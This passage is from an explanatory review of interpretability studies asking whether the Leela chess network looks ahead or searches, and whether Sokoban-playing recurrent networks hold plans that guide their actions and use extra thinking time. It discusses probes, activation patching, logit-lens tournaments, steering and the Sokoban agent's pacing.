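which is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in the two sets together. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of each 100. In positions where the top move led by at least 80 percentage points it was 1.63%, or about three features. When the lead was at most 20 points it rose to 8.39%, and when both moves started from the same square, to 13.7%. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%.

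The candidates also have little influence on each other. In the confident positions, removing a feature changed later features behind the *same* move by 67.1% on average, but features behind the *other* move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning.

The architecture accounts for some of the separation. BT4, like the older network, scores a move from the final lists for its source and target squares. Lin and colleagues found that by the last layer nearly all the influence on a move comes from features on those two squares, so moves between different squares will tend to rely on different features in the late layers whatever happens earlier. In the confident positions, the second move also has a probability of at most 10%, so it is hardly a serious rival. We would also expect low overlap from a large collection of heuristics that each add to one move's score. The measurement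 supports Cruz's finding that the network handles candidate moves separately, but it does not show that the network computes where each one leads.

### A mate in one that depends on a distant pawn

One of Lin and colleagues' positions shows how this differs from an explicit comparison of outcomes. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The position is an exception, since BT4 solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles in a separate test.

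The features behind the mating move make sense in chess terms. Three of them, in layers 1, 7 and 8, represent the d3 bishop's control of h7. When the experimenters subtracted twice these features' normal contribution, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that the black rook on f7 defends. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook's path, but not on h7. Copying its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, reduced the probability of the mating move to 9.3%.

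Then the experimenters removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, and the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Ablating only the feature that detects a pawn on g2 raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues infer that the network gives too much weight to defence. The pawn guards h3, where the white queen stands, and without that protection the network favours moving the queen. This may be part of the explanation, but the individual steps they tested have small effects. Suppressing the feature they associate with the queen's protection raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn raised it by 63.

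The scores BT4 gives the moves before converting them into probabilities are more revealing. Without the pawn, the mate's score rises from 2.04 to 3.59, while the pawn capture falls from 2.26 to −2.29 and the queen capture from 1.95 to −1.42. The mate gains less than either rival loses. A program that searched just one move ahead would play the mate however it rated the alternatives, because no outcome is better. BT4 gives several moves high scores, including the mate, so a change that makes the other moves worse can decide whether the mate ranks first.

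### The case against learned search

A user of the forum LessWrong, p.b., argued in a comment on Jenner and colleagues' post that the knight sacrifice could be a learned pattern several moves long. Later, in September 2024, p.b. published a test of this view, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

The test uses the value head, which estimates the network's chance of winning. If the network plays the knight move because it has found the mate, this estimate should be very high, since the value head reads the same layers and, as Sandmann and colleagues describe, has learned to predict how games end. If the network plays the move because such sacrifices are often good, it may choose correctly and still underestimate its chance of winning.

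p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers design their problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in ordinary games, so a network that relies only on familiar patterns should do poorly on them. After p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, a chess engine that searches explicitly, 54,424 remained. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning move, and 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

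The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. But its average estimate of the chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved and about 30% for those it missed. The estimate for solved mates did not depend on how many moves the mate took. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero, even though White was winning and the network had chosen the winning move. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas each extra move makes the calculation harder for a human or a search program.

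In p.b.'s view, this means that deliberate calculation may contribute occasionally to the network's skill but is not a substantial source of it. Jenner replied that many of the problems are probably too hard for the network, which often gets the first move right because it looks natural. If so, an estimate of 40% would mean that the network had not worked out the line, and would be little evidence about puzzles where it had. His team had used a weaker network to filter out puzzles that could be solved by such luck. He predicted that his team's experiments would show smaller effects if run on the composed problems, and that the network would often find the first move but get later ones wrong. According to p.b., such a filter would have drawn the opposite complaint, that it selected problems that transformers in general are bad at.

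The value-head result is strong evidence that the network did not find the mates in composed problems by calculation. If it had, a deficit in material should not have mattered. The result is weaker evidence about the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, because ablating L12H12 on those puzzles also lowered the estimated chance of winning.

The comparison by length is weaker evidence. One reason p.b. gives for the trend is that composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they choose stranger first moves. The trend may therefore come from how the problems were composed. On puzzles from ordinary Lichess games, Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend, with BT4's accuracy falling from 97.0% for mates in two to 89.0% for mates in three and 70.7% for mates in five. This decline fits look-ahead that weakens with distance, but it also fits pattern recognition,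 because longer patterns are rarer and harder to learn.

If a network carried out successive steps of a search in successive layers, we might expect longer tactics to need later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) offers an indirect test in Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players and takes the rating of the player to imitate as an input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the influence on moves towards later attention layers, by 0.52 to 0.88 of a layer for moves that fork king and queen. But quiet moves and blunders also shifted, and mates in one, two and three moves did not differ clearly, so the use of later layers is not in itself a sign of looking further ahead. The result bears only weakly on Leela, because Maia-3 is trained to play like people and Litman measured the effect of its skill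 setting.

### Combinations that were missing from training

Both sides of the dispute agree that testing generalisation to new combinations would help distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. In the comment thread *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, p.b. proposed a thought experiment in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. One type of mate is removed from the training examples for mate prediction but kept in those for choosing moves. A network that looks ahead could follow its own chosen moves to the end and recognise the mate there. p.b. expected instead that the network would play the right moves without predicting the mate, as a network that matches patterns would.

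Jenner thought the network would probably succeed if the missing type was narrow, because the two outputs share most of their computation. He was less sure about a broad category, such as all back-rank mates. But even success there would not establish step-by-step look-ahead, since shared features could carry a familiar pattern from one output to the other without it.

An experiment with a different network comes closer to controlling the training data. Ruoss et al. (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had shown that a transformer can imitate Stockfish imperfectly but well enough to reach a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters on that study's data after removing every position with material that only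 a pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens. The network played the full solution correctly in 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and in 54.7% of puzzles with the kinds of material removed from its training data.

A table of memorised positions could not do this. The network must be combining what it knows about pieces and squares in new ways, although an extra queen may leave most of a familiar tactic intact. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, the network was better at making legal moves than at choosing strong ones. Its moves were legal 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2.0%.

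Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Against opponents on Lichess, many of them human, its rating was about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while people, like the network, lose the benefit of familiar patterns and memorised openings.

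### Search, or patterns scored in parallel?

Leela's network meets part of the definition of search. In Cruz's puzzles with two good moves, it represents parts of two lines at once, and both affect the result. The network could still be searching even though no exchange between the lines is visible, because a search program could evaluate each line separately and compare only the final values.

The evidence is weakest on whether Leela evaluates outcomes. A search program evaluates the position that a line leads to, but no experiment has found that Leela represents the whole board as it would stand after the knight sacrifice and the capture. Jenner writes that the team's first idea was to probe for future boards, but they did not know what form such a representation would take, especially if several futures were plausible. The opponent's replies decide whether a line works, but experiments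 have so far shown no clear direct effect of these replies on Leela's choice of move.

The evidence therefore fits a network that has learned patterns spanning several moves, reuses them at different points in a line and applies them to several candidate moves in parallel. This still counts as look-ahead, but nobody has shown that it is search. Jenner similarly finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and he expects that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns.

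An experiment on the opponent's reply could strengthen the case that Leela searches. In a puzzle where White has two good lines, A and B, an experimenter could edit the network's representation of Black's reply so that the reply refutes A, while leaving the information about White's own moves intact. If the network evaluates outcomes, it should switch to B, even if its training games never contained that refutation.

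## Does the look-ahead decide which move Leela plays?

Most experiments on look-ahead use puzzles that Leela's network solves. If the network represents the rook's mate and also plays the knight sacrifice that prepares it, this suggests that the look-ahead explains the move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on puzzles that the network gets wrong. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, they report that the network often represents the winning line in these puzzles too. The representation makes the winning move more likely, but another move has a higher probability by the end of the forward pass.

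### Reading a policy from every layer

Each layer adds its results to the 64 lists it receives, so the lists keep a broadly similar format throughout the network. An experimenter can therefore skip the remaining layers and convert an intermediate state directly into move probabilities. This technique, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. To read layer 5, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally through that layer and replace everything later layers would add with zeros. They keep the rescaling steps between layers and pass the result to the component that scores moves. This gives them a full set of move probabilities from the input and from each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

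They entered all these policies in a tournament where each pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. The policy read from the input is rated 351, and the final output is rated 2268. (Elo ratings depend on the pool of opponents, so 2268 does not contradict the Lichess rating above 2600 that Jenner and colleagues report.) The rating climbs to 993 by layer 5 and then rises slowly to 1117 at layer 11. The last three layers raise it to 1356, 1670 and 2268, which is 60% of the total gain.

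The network's top-ranked move changes from layer to layer. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black gives up a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6. The top-ranked move is usually a capture in the first few layers, a queen check that only loses the queen in layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move in layer 12. The knight move's probability rises from 28% at layer 12 to 49% at layer 13 and 88% in the output. In a sample of 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers' ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. Other chess networks can behave differently. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) found that the early layers of a chess-playing language model already identify moves that its final layer ranks highly.

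The network may already represent the winning line at a layer where its policy is still weak, because information about the rook's mate cannot affect the knight move's score while that information is still on h4. Playing strength begins to rise steeply at layer 12, where head L12H12 moves such information to the first move's target square.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then loses

Leela's final output solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In many of the puzzles it fails, an earlier layer had the solution and a later one replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. This capture is the top move at every layer from 0 to 13. Its probability reaches 88% at layer 12, then drops to 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output. The top move in the final output, at 37%,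 retreats the queen to c8, which leaves Black almost five pawns behind by Stockfish's evaluation.

To collect more examples, the team applied filters modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues to the Lichess puzzle database. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the corresponding filters for solved puzzles left 23,601. The team also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of various sizes.

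Some of these failures are narrow. In one puzzle, the network gives the winning queen sacrifice 36.0% and a pawn move 36.1%. But the errors follow a pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and its first move is usually a check, a capture or both. In 68.3% of them, the network plays a quiet move instead.

### Is the look-ahead still working?

A correct move at an intermediate layer does not by itself show look-ahead. In the example, the capture on f1 already has a 46% probability after layer 0, when the network has had little chance to work out a mate. The early layers favour captures in general, and this capture happens to win. A middle layer might solve a puzzle by luck, and the later layers might only be correcting a crude rule.

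To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three main tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. The team compared these patches with patches on random squares and judged look-ahead to be present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these puzzles may just be harder for probes to read.

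In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing one weight in attention head L12H12, from the third move's target square to the first move's, did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Among four other heads that Cruz had identified, the team found a similar pattern in L12H17 and L13H3 but no visible effect in L11H10 and L11H13.

In a more demanding test, the team checked whether the intermediate solution depends on this information. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the largest other weight in that head. Zeroing the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

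In a large minority of these puzzles, the network has the right move at layer 13 because of information about a later move. In the rest, the right move stays ranked first. The information may reach it by other routes, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, but simpler rules may also be enough to support the move. The claim that the network computes a solution by looking ahead and then discards it is best supported for the large minority.

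### The last feed-forward step

The right move ranks first at layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The attention part of layer 14, the last step that moves information between squares, raises this to 63.4%. After the feed-forward part, which is the final step, the figure is zero by the definition of a forgotten puzzle. The feed-forward part moves no information between squares, so it can only change how the information already on a square affects the move scores.

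The last layer is still useful overall. It adds about 600 Elo points, and layer 13 ranks the right move first in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the output solves. Across the two sets, the last layer fixes about 5,500 puzzles that layer 13 gets wrong and spoils about 3,800 that layer 13 gets right. Removing it would let Leela find many of the sacrifices it now misses, but would make it a much weaker player.

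### Steering away from safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety. They measured this with Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation consists of hand-written terms for features such as king safety. For a term *c* and a layer *ℓ*, they computed

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

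where *s* is the present position, *s*<sub>m</sub> is the position after move *m*, and *π*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability of that move at layer *ℓ*. The result is the average change in the term if the network played from that layer's policy. In positions from computer games, the early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the enemy king. The late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

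This trend coincides with the loss of the solutions, but that does not show that one causes the other, so the team steered the network. They found the change to the activations that would most increase the final policy's preference for a given term, averaged it over ordinary positions, and added or subtracted the result on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13. On puzzles the team had not used to choose the steering strength, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. On the full general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped far less.

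However, the solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles start with a forcing move (a capture, a check or a sacrifice), so any push towards such moves should help. The best setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, which suggests that it does more than undo an override. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a push towards forcing moves explains the gains by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes these moves from others. Terms that distinguished them better tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related terms recovered more than this relationship predicts, so a push towards forcing moves is probably only part of the explanation.

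Steering at layer 2 gives more direct evidence. It recovers 240 forgotten puzzles, and in these the right move's probability stays close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the move's gain in log odds comes in the last layer. Steering therefore works mainly by weakening the last layer's effect on the solution, rather than by helping the network find it.

The evidence for a safety preference is good but incomplete. Stockfish's terms are proxies for whatever the network has learned, and the team applied them only to the position one move later. The team has not worked out how the last feed-forward step implements the preference, and all its causal experiments use one network. Lin and colleagues similarly explained BT4's failure to play a mate in one by saying it overweighted defence, but that was a single position. The steering results come only from puzzles, so they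 do not show how much strength a bolder network would lose in ordinary games.

The preferred move is also sometimes unsafe. In forgotten puzzles, the network gives an average of 27% of its probability to moves that leave it more than two pawns behind.

### What more search recovers

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the tree searches that the network learned to imitate also missed the sacrifices, in which case the network would be doing what its training rewarded. They ran the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. By the error measure used in training, layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles.

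The network therefore fails by the standard of its own training. The team thinks these positions most likely never occurred in the training games, and that a preference useful in ordinary positions carried over to them.

The full engine's tree search corrects most of the errors. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the right first move, by the number of positions it may search. When it may search only one, it plays the policy's top move.

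| Policy that guides the search | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because the value head usually recognises the win once the right move is on the board. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is only 21.6% in the puzzle position, but 75.6% after the right move. This looks odd if the network has already found the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low first estimate with a standard relation between the value of a position and the values of the positions that follow it:

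$$V(s) \approx \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Here *π*(*m*) is the final policy's probability for each move, and *V* is the estimated chance of winning for the player who moves first. The right-hand side averages 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The value head seems to predict the result of the network's usual play, which in these puzzles usually misses the win.

This complicates p.b.'s argument from low estimates in composed chess problems, since a low estimate could also mean that the network gave a lot of probability to other moves. But that would not easily explain why a large material deficit brought the estimate almost to zero.

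### When a plan is active but does not settle the move

In a forgotten puzzle, zeroing the L12H12 weight usually makes the winning move less likely, but the network's first choice was already a different move. The represented future therefore affects the winning move's log odds without deciding which move is played. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues require that changing a represented plan would change the action, which log odds alone cannot show. Finding a plan inside a forward pass therefore does not yet tell us what decided the move.

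The same holds if p.b. is right that the apparent look-ahead is a learned pattern several moves long. One learned pattern would then favour the sacrifice, but another that favours safe play would outweigh it.

Conversely, a wrong move is weak evidence that the network did not look ahead. In some of Cruz's composed positions, the network missed both mates, but an intermediate layer may have ranked one of them first before the last layer replaced it. Reading the policy from each layer in those positions would help distinguish this explanation from a lack of familiar patterns.

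## Does the Sokoban network hold a plan that guides what it does?

Disturbing the Leela network's representation of a future move makes its best move less likely. But nobody has replaced one future move with another in Leela and seen the network change its present move to match. Researchers have done this with networks that play Sokoban. These networks also build their plans over several steps of the game, so researchers can read a plan as it forms and compare it with what the network later does.

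### Pushes that cannot be undone

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls, with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

The player cannot pull boxes, so many pushes are permanent. To push a box left, the player must stand to its right, so a box in a corner can never move again. A box against a long wall can slide along it but not leave it. Even a push onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the only corridor to the other targets. The effects of such a mistake may not appear for dozens of moves, and the game gives no sign that the level has become unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is, in general,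 as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

Most of the experiments use levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has four boxes in an 8 × 8 area. The unfiltered set includes 900,000 levels for training. The medium set contains only levels that a simple network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set contains only levels that a stronger network failed to solve in the same number of attempts.

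### A state that persists between moves

The same team designed the DRC. Its main version has three layers, and each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layers are ConvLSTMs. Like a convolutional network, each layer updates a square's memory from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Like an LSTM (long short-term memory), it computes at each update how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

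In each tick, the three layers run one after another. All three receive the encoded board, and the first also receives what the last layer produced in the previous tick. The network runs three ticks for each step of the game. If *i*<sub>t</sub> is the encoded board at step *t*, and *f* stands for one run through the three layers, the hidden state *s* develops as

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t,\, s_{t,n-1}) \ \text{ for } n = 1, 2, 3, \qquad s_t = s_{t,3}$$

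The network therefore applies nine layers of computation before each action, starting from the state left by the previous step. After the third tick, two small components convert the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. A single layer moves detailed information only one square, so the far end of a long route cannot immediately affect the near end. Each layer also receives a coarse summary of the whole board, which carries information across the board faster.

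The design has no built-in component that predicts the next board or stores a tree of moves. The network learns by playing, and receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and pays a small penalty for every step. Training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the network estimated. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning because it uses no explicit model of the environment. Unlike Leela's network, which learned to imitate the results of tree searches, the DRC had no searches to imitate, so if it plans, it learned to do so because planning earned more reward.

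### What the behaviour suggested

Guez and colleagues chose a behaviourist approach, judging the network by what it did without looking inside it. They said a planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time to think. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. In their view, definitions that require an explicit model prioritise the mechanism over its effect, which is foresight.

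The DRC did well by these standards. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new unfiltered levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and three designs with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. When the team trained the DRC on only 10,000 levels, its success was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5% lower for a smaller version. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

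Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by forcing the DRC to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the layers kept running. The DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A recurrent network whose memory had no spatial layout did not improve.

These results would be surprising if the network had memorised levels, but less so if it relied on heuristics. A good set of rules about boxes, walls and corridors would also transfer to new levels, and a recurrent network might need several ticks to apply them all. To distinguish planning from heuristics, researchers had to find out what the hidden state represents.

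### Reading a route from the hidden state

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. They guessed that a planning network would represent what was going to happen on individual squares, and looked for representations of two things: the direction in which a box will next leave a square, and the direction in which the player will next step onto it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

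The correct value depends on what the network goes on to do, so the experimenters could label a square only after the episode had ended. They trained probes to predict the label from the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for that square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a route on its own. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board. Adding the numbers for the surrounding squares barely helped, so the network seems to store the information about each square in that square's own numbers.

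The raw board is a weak comparison because a probe given one square of it has no information about the rest of the level, while the network's activations for that square can reflect the whole level. The way the predictions fit together is stronger evidence. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from particular boxes to particular targets, often early in the episode. The probe predicts the direction for each square separately, so it cannot have arranged the arrows into routes. Many of these plans contained errors, more often in the player's path than in the boxes' routes, and the network almost always corrected them later.

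Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC for about eight times as long and probed it on hard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. That figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming. For comparison, the median solution to an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps. Cruz found that probes of Leela's network could barely read the 7th move.

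### Making the network take the longer route

To test whether the network uses these marks, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. In one set, the player can reach the boxes by either of two paths. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets and a fourth can travel to its target by either of two routes. Without intervention, the network chooses the shorter solution. The team designed 25 levels of each type and made 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

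The experimenters then added the probe's vectors to the hidden state. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route to a single square at its start. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows how often this happened when the team edited each of the three layers. The figures in brackets are for random vectors of similar size.

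| What should take the longer route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The layer 3 result for boxes is the most convincing, although the figure for the player, 98.8%, is higher. Random vectors also sent the player the long way in more than a quarter of cases, and their success varied greatly between vectors. Almost any disturbance on the short path may therefore be enough to divert the player. In layer 3, however, random vectors hardly ever made the network push a box along the longer route.

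The experimenters specified only the first square of the long route, and the network had to supply the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan they decoded after the edit covered the whole long route, so the network did more than follow one instruction at a time. However, the "never" marks stayed in place throughout the level. Without them, the edits succeeded less often, and the success rate fell much more for the player's path than for the boxes.

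A further experiment made the network play better. In these levels, the player starts beside a box that is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the first box onto the near target earns an immediate reward, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The network made this mistake in all 200 levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved most of them when it had time to compute before its first move.

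In one version of the experiment, the team marked the entrance square as one that the player would later step onto on the way into the corridor, but did not edit the direction of the box. When they made this change in layer 2, the network often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Editing a represented future step changed the present push to suit it, and this kind of evidence is still missing for Leela. The network may be using a simple rule, such as not leaving a box where the player needs to walk, but that rule would still act on a represented future move, so it would count as look-ahead.

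### Weaker control in hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that these handcrafted levels mostly do not require long-term planning. They intervened instead at about 24,000 points in hard levels, changing one step of the plan at a time. If *h* is the list of activations for a square and *p* is the probe's vector for the desired direction, their edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p\bigr)$$

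The probe's score for that direction is *h* · *p*. The edit raises the score to a chosen level *α* with the smallest possible change, and does nothing if the score is already higher. The experimenters also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

Edits made with the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases, but those made with the player probe succeeded in only 7.1%. Box edits tended to fail when the new push would obviously have ruined the level, such as by moving a box against a wall it would later have to leave. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the rate to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. These figures are best read as upper estimates, because three attempts also give more opportunities to succeed by chance.

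Bush and colleagues could redirect the player almost at will, but the player probe failed here because the task was harder. In their handcrafted levels, the alternative path also led to a solution, and they discouraged the whole short path at every step. In a hard level, most alternatives to the planned step are bad, and editing one square leaves the rest of the hidden state still encoding the old plan. The follow-up study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which located the plan in particular channels, also found problems with the probes.

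Another likely reason, which both teams suspect, is that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes and works out the player's movements from that. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues could steer the player more effectively by editing the box's direction than by editing the player's. If the player's path follows from the plan for the boxes, the network can restore an edited path as long as the box plan stays the same.

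### How firmly does the network hold its plan?

The interventions also show that the network can change its plan partway through. In the almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped intervening. On the fifth step, the network formed a shorter plan and followed it. In another level with two equally good paths, the undisturbed network moved the player three steps to the right, then back, and then to the left. Editing the plan on the first step was enough to keep the player on one side.

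The network also sometimes keeps a plan after a better route becomes available. Bush and colleagues changed some levels while the network was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another way in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall, opening a shortcut, it switched to the shorter route in three examples but kept the old plan in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens. Still, we might expect a network that stores its plan to keep an outdated one sometimes, whereas a network that worked everything out afresh would have no earlier plan to keep.

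### What the network does with extra time

Standing still may help the network because it gives it time to improve a plan held in its hidden state. Bush and colleagues held the player in place for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The predictions of the player's and boxes' later movements became steadily more accurate. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

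The levels with corridors show how this affects behaviour. The team varied the corridor length and measured how many forced idle steps, or thinking steps, the network needed to solve at least half the levels at each length. It needed none for corridors of two squares, two for ten squares and three for 14. In examples with the longest corridors, the network at first planned to push the nearby box onto the target. Over the following steps, the decoded path extended backward from the far end of the corridor, and when it reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed.

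The gain is smaller in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. They then looked at levels the network solved only with these steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it moved a box in a way that cut off another box from its target. After six thinking steps, it pushed the boxes in a different order and solved the level.

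More thinking time does not always help the network. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. On another level, thinking led it to a slower solution. A program that searched systematically and kept the best plan so far would not get worse with more time. The network's hidden state keeps changing for as long as the layers run, and it was trained only with the delays that occur in normal play.

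Bush and colleagues also examined copies of their network saved every million steps early in training. The copies whose plans the probes decoded most accurately also gained the most from thinking steps. This fits the idea that thinking helps by improving the plan, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation adds little to the evidence from the interventions.

### Walking in circles to gain time

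In normal play, the network isn't forced to wait, and the original version has no action for standing still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a cycle without touching a box and returns to where it started. They propose that the network gains computation this way. Each step in the cycle runs three more ticks, and the hidden state carries the results forward. This could explain why training doesn't eliminate the cycles, even though every step is penalized.

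They recorded 13,702 cycles in medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They also compared cycles in hard levels with steps taken at the same point in other episodes. The probe's predictions had an F1 score of 51.1 at the start of a cycle and 68.1 at the other steps, so the network tends to pace when its plan is poor. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at the other steps, and the planned routes grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37.

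However, the team matched the steps by time, not by the quality of the plan, so the faster improvement could come partly from starting with a worse plan, which has more room to improve. Their interventions provide better evidence. When they forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When the network was about to begin a cycle, they also made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the player then followed the same path as it would have after the cycle for at least 30 steps, so the network evidently needed only the extra time.

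Finally, the team trained new versions that could choose to stand still, at a lower penalty than for moving. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more these networks did it and the less they walked in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, and the team thinks a small fraction are accidental.

The DRC therefore performs actions whose main effect is on its own later computation. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing purposeful, but the network may not represent pacing as a means to an end. A probe they trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. Training may simply have made certain movements more likely when the plan is incomplete, because networks with that tendency ruined fewer levels.

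### Planning without a hidden state

Both teams also trained a ResNet, a network with many layers but no recurrence. It runs once on the board to choose an action, and nothing carries over to the next step. In this respect it resembles the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied. If the plan in the DRC depended on recurrence, the ResNet should not have a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues contradict themselves about their ResNet. In the introduction, they write that only their third finding, pacing, holds for it. In the appendix, they write that only the first finding holds, which is that the network represents a plan, and that the ResNet cannot pace because it has no state. The appendix must be right. A stateless network has the same activations whenever the player returns to the same square of an unchanged board, so walking in a cycle gives it no further computation.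 If it always takes its top-ranked action, it will repeat the cycle until time runs out. The sentence in the introduction also refers to "Findings 3-3" for another network where the appendix has findings 1 to 3, so the mistake looks like a faulty cross-reference.

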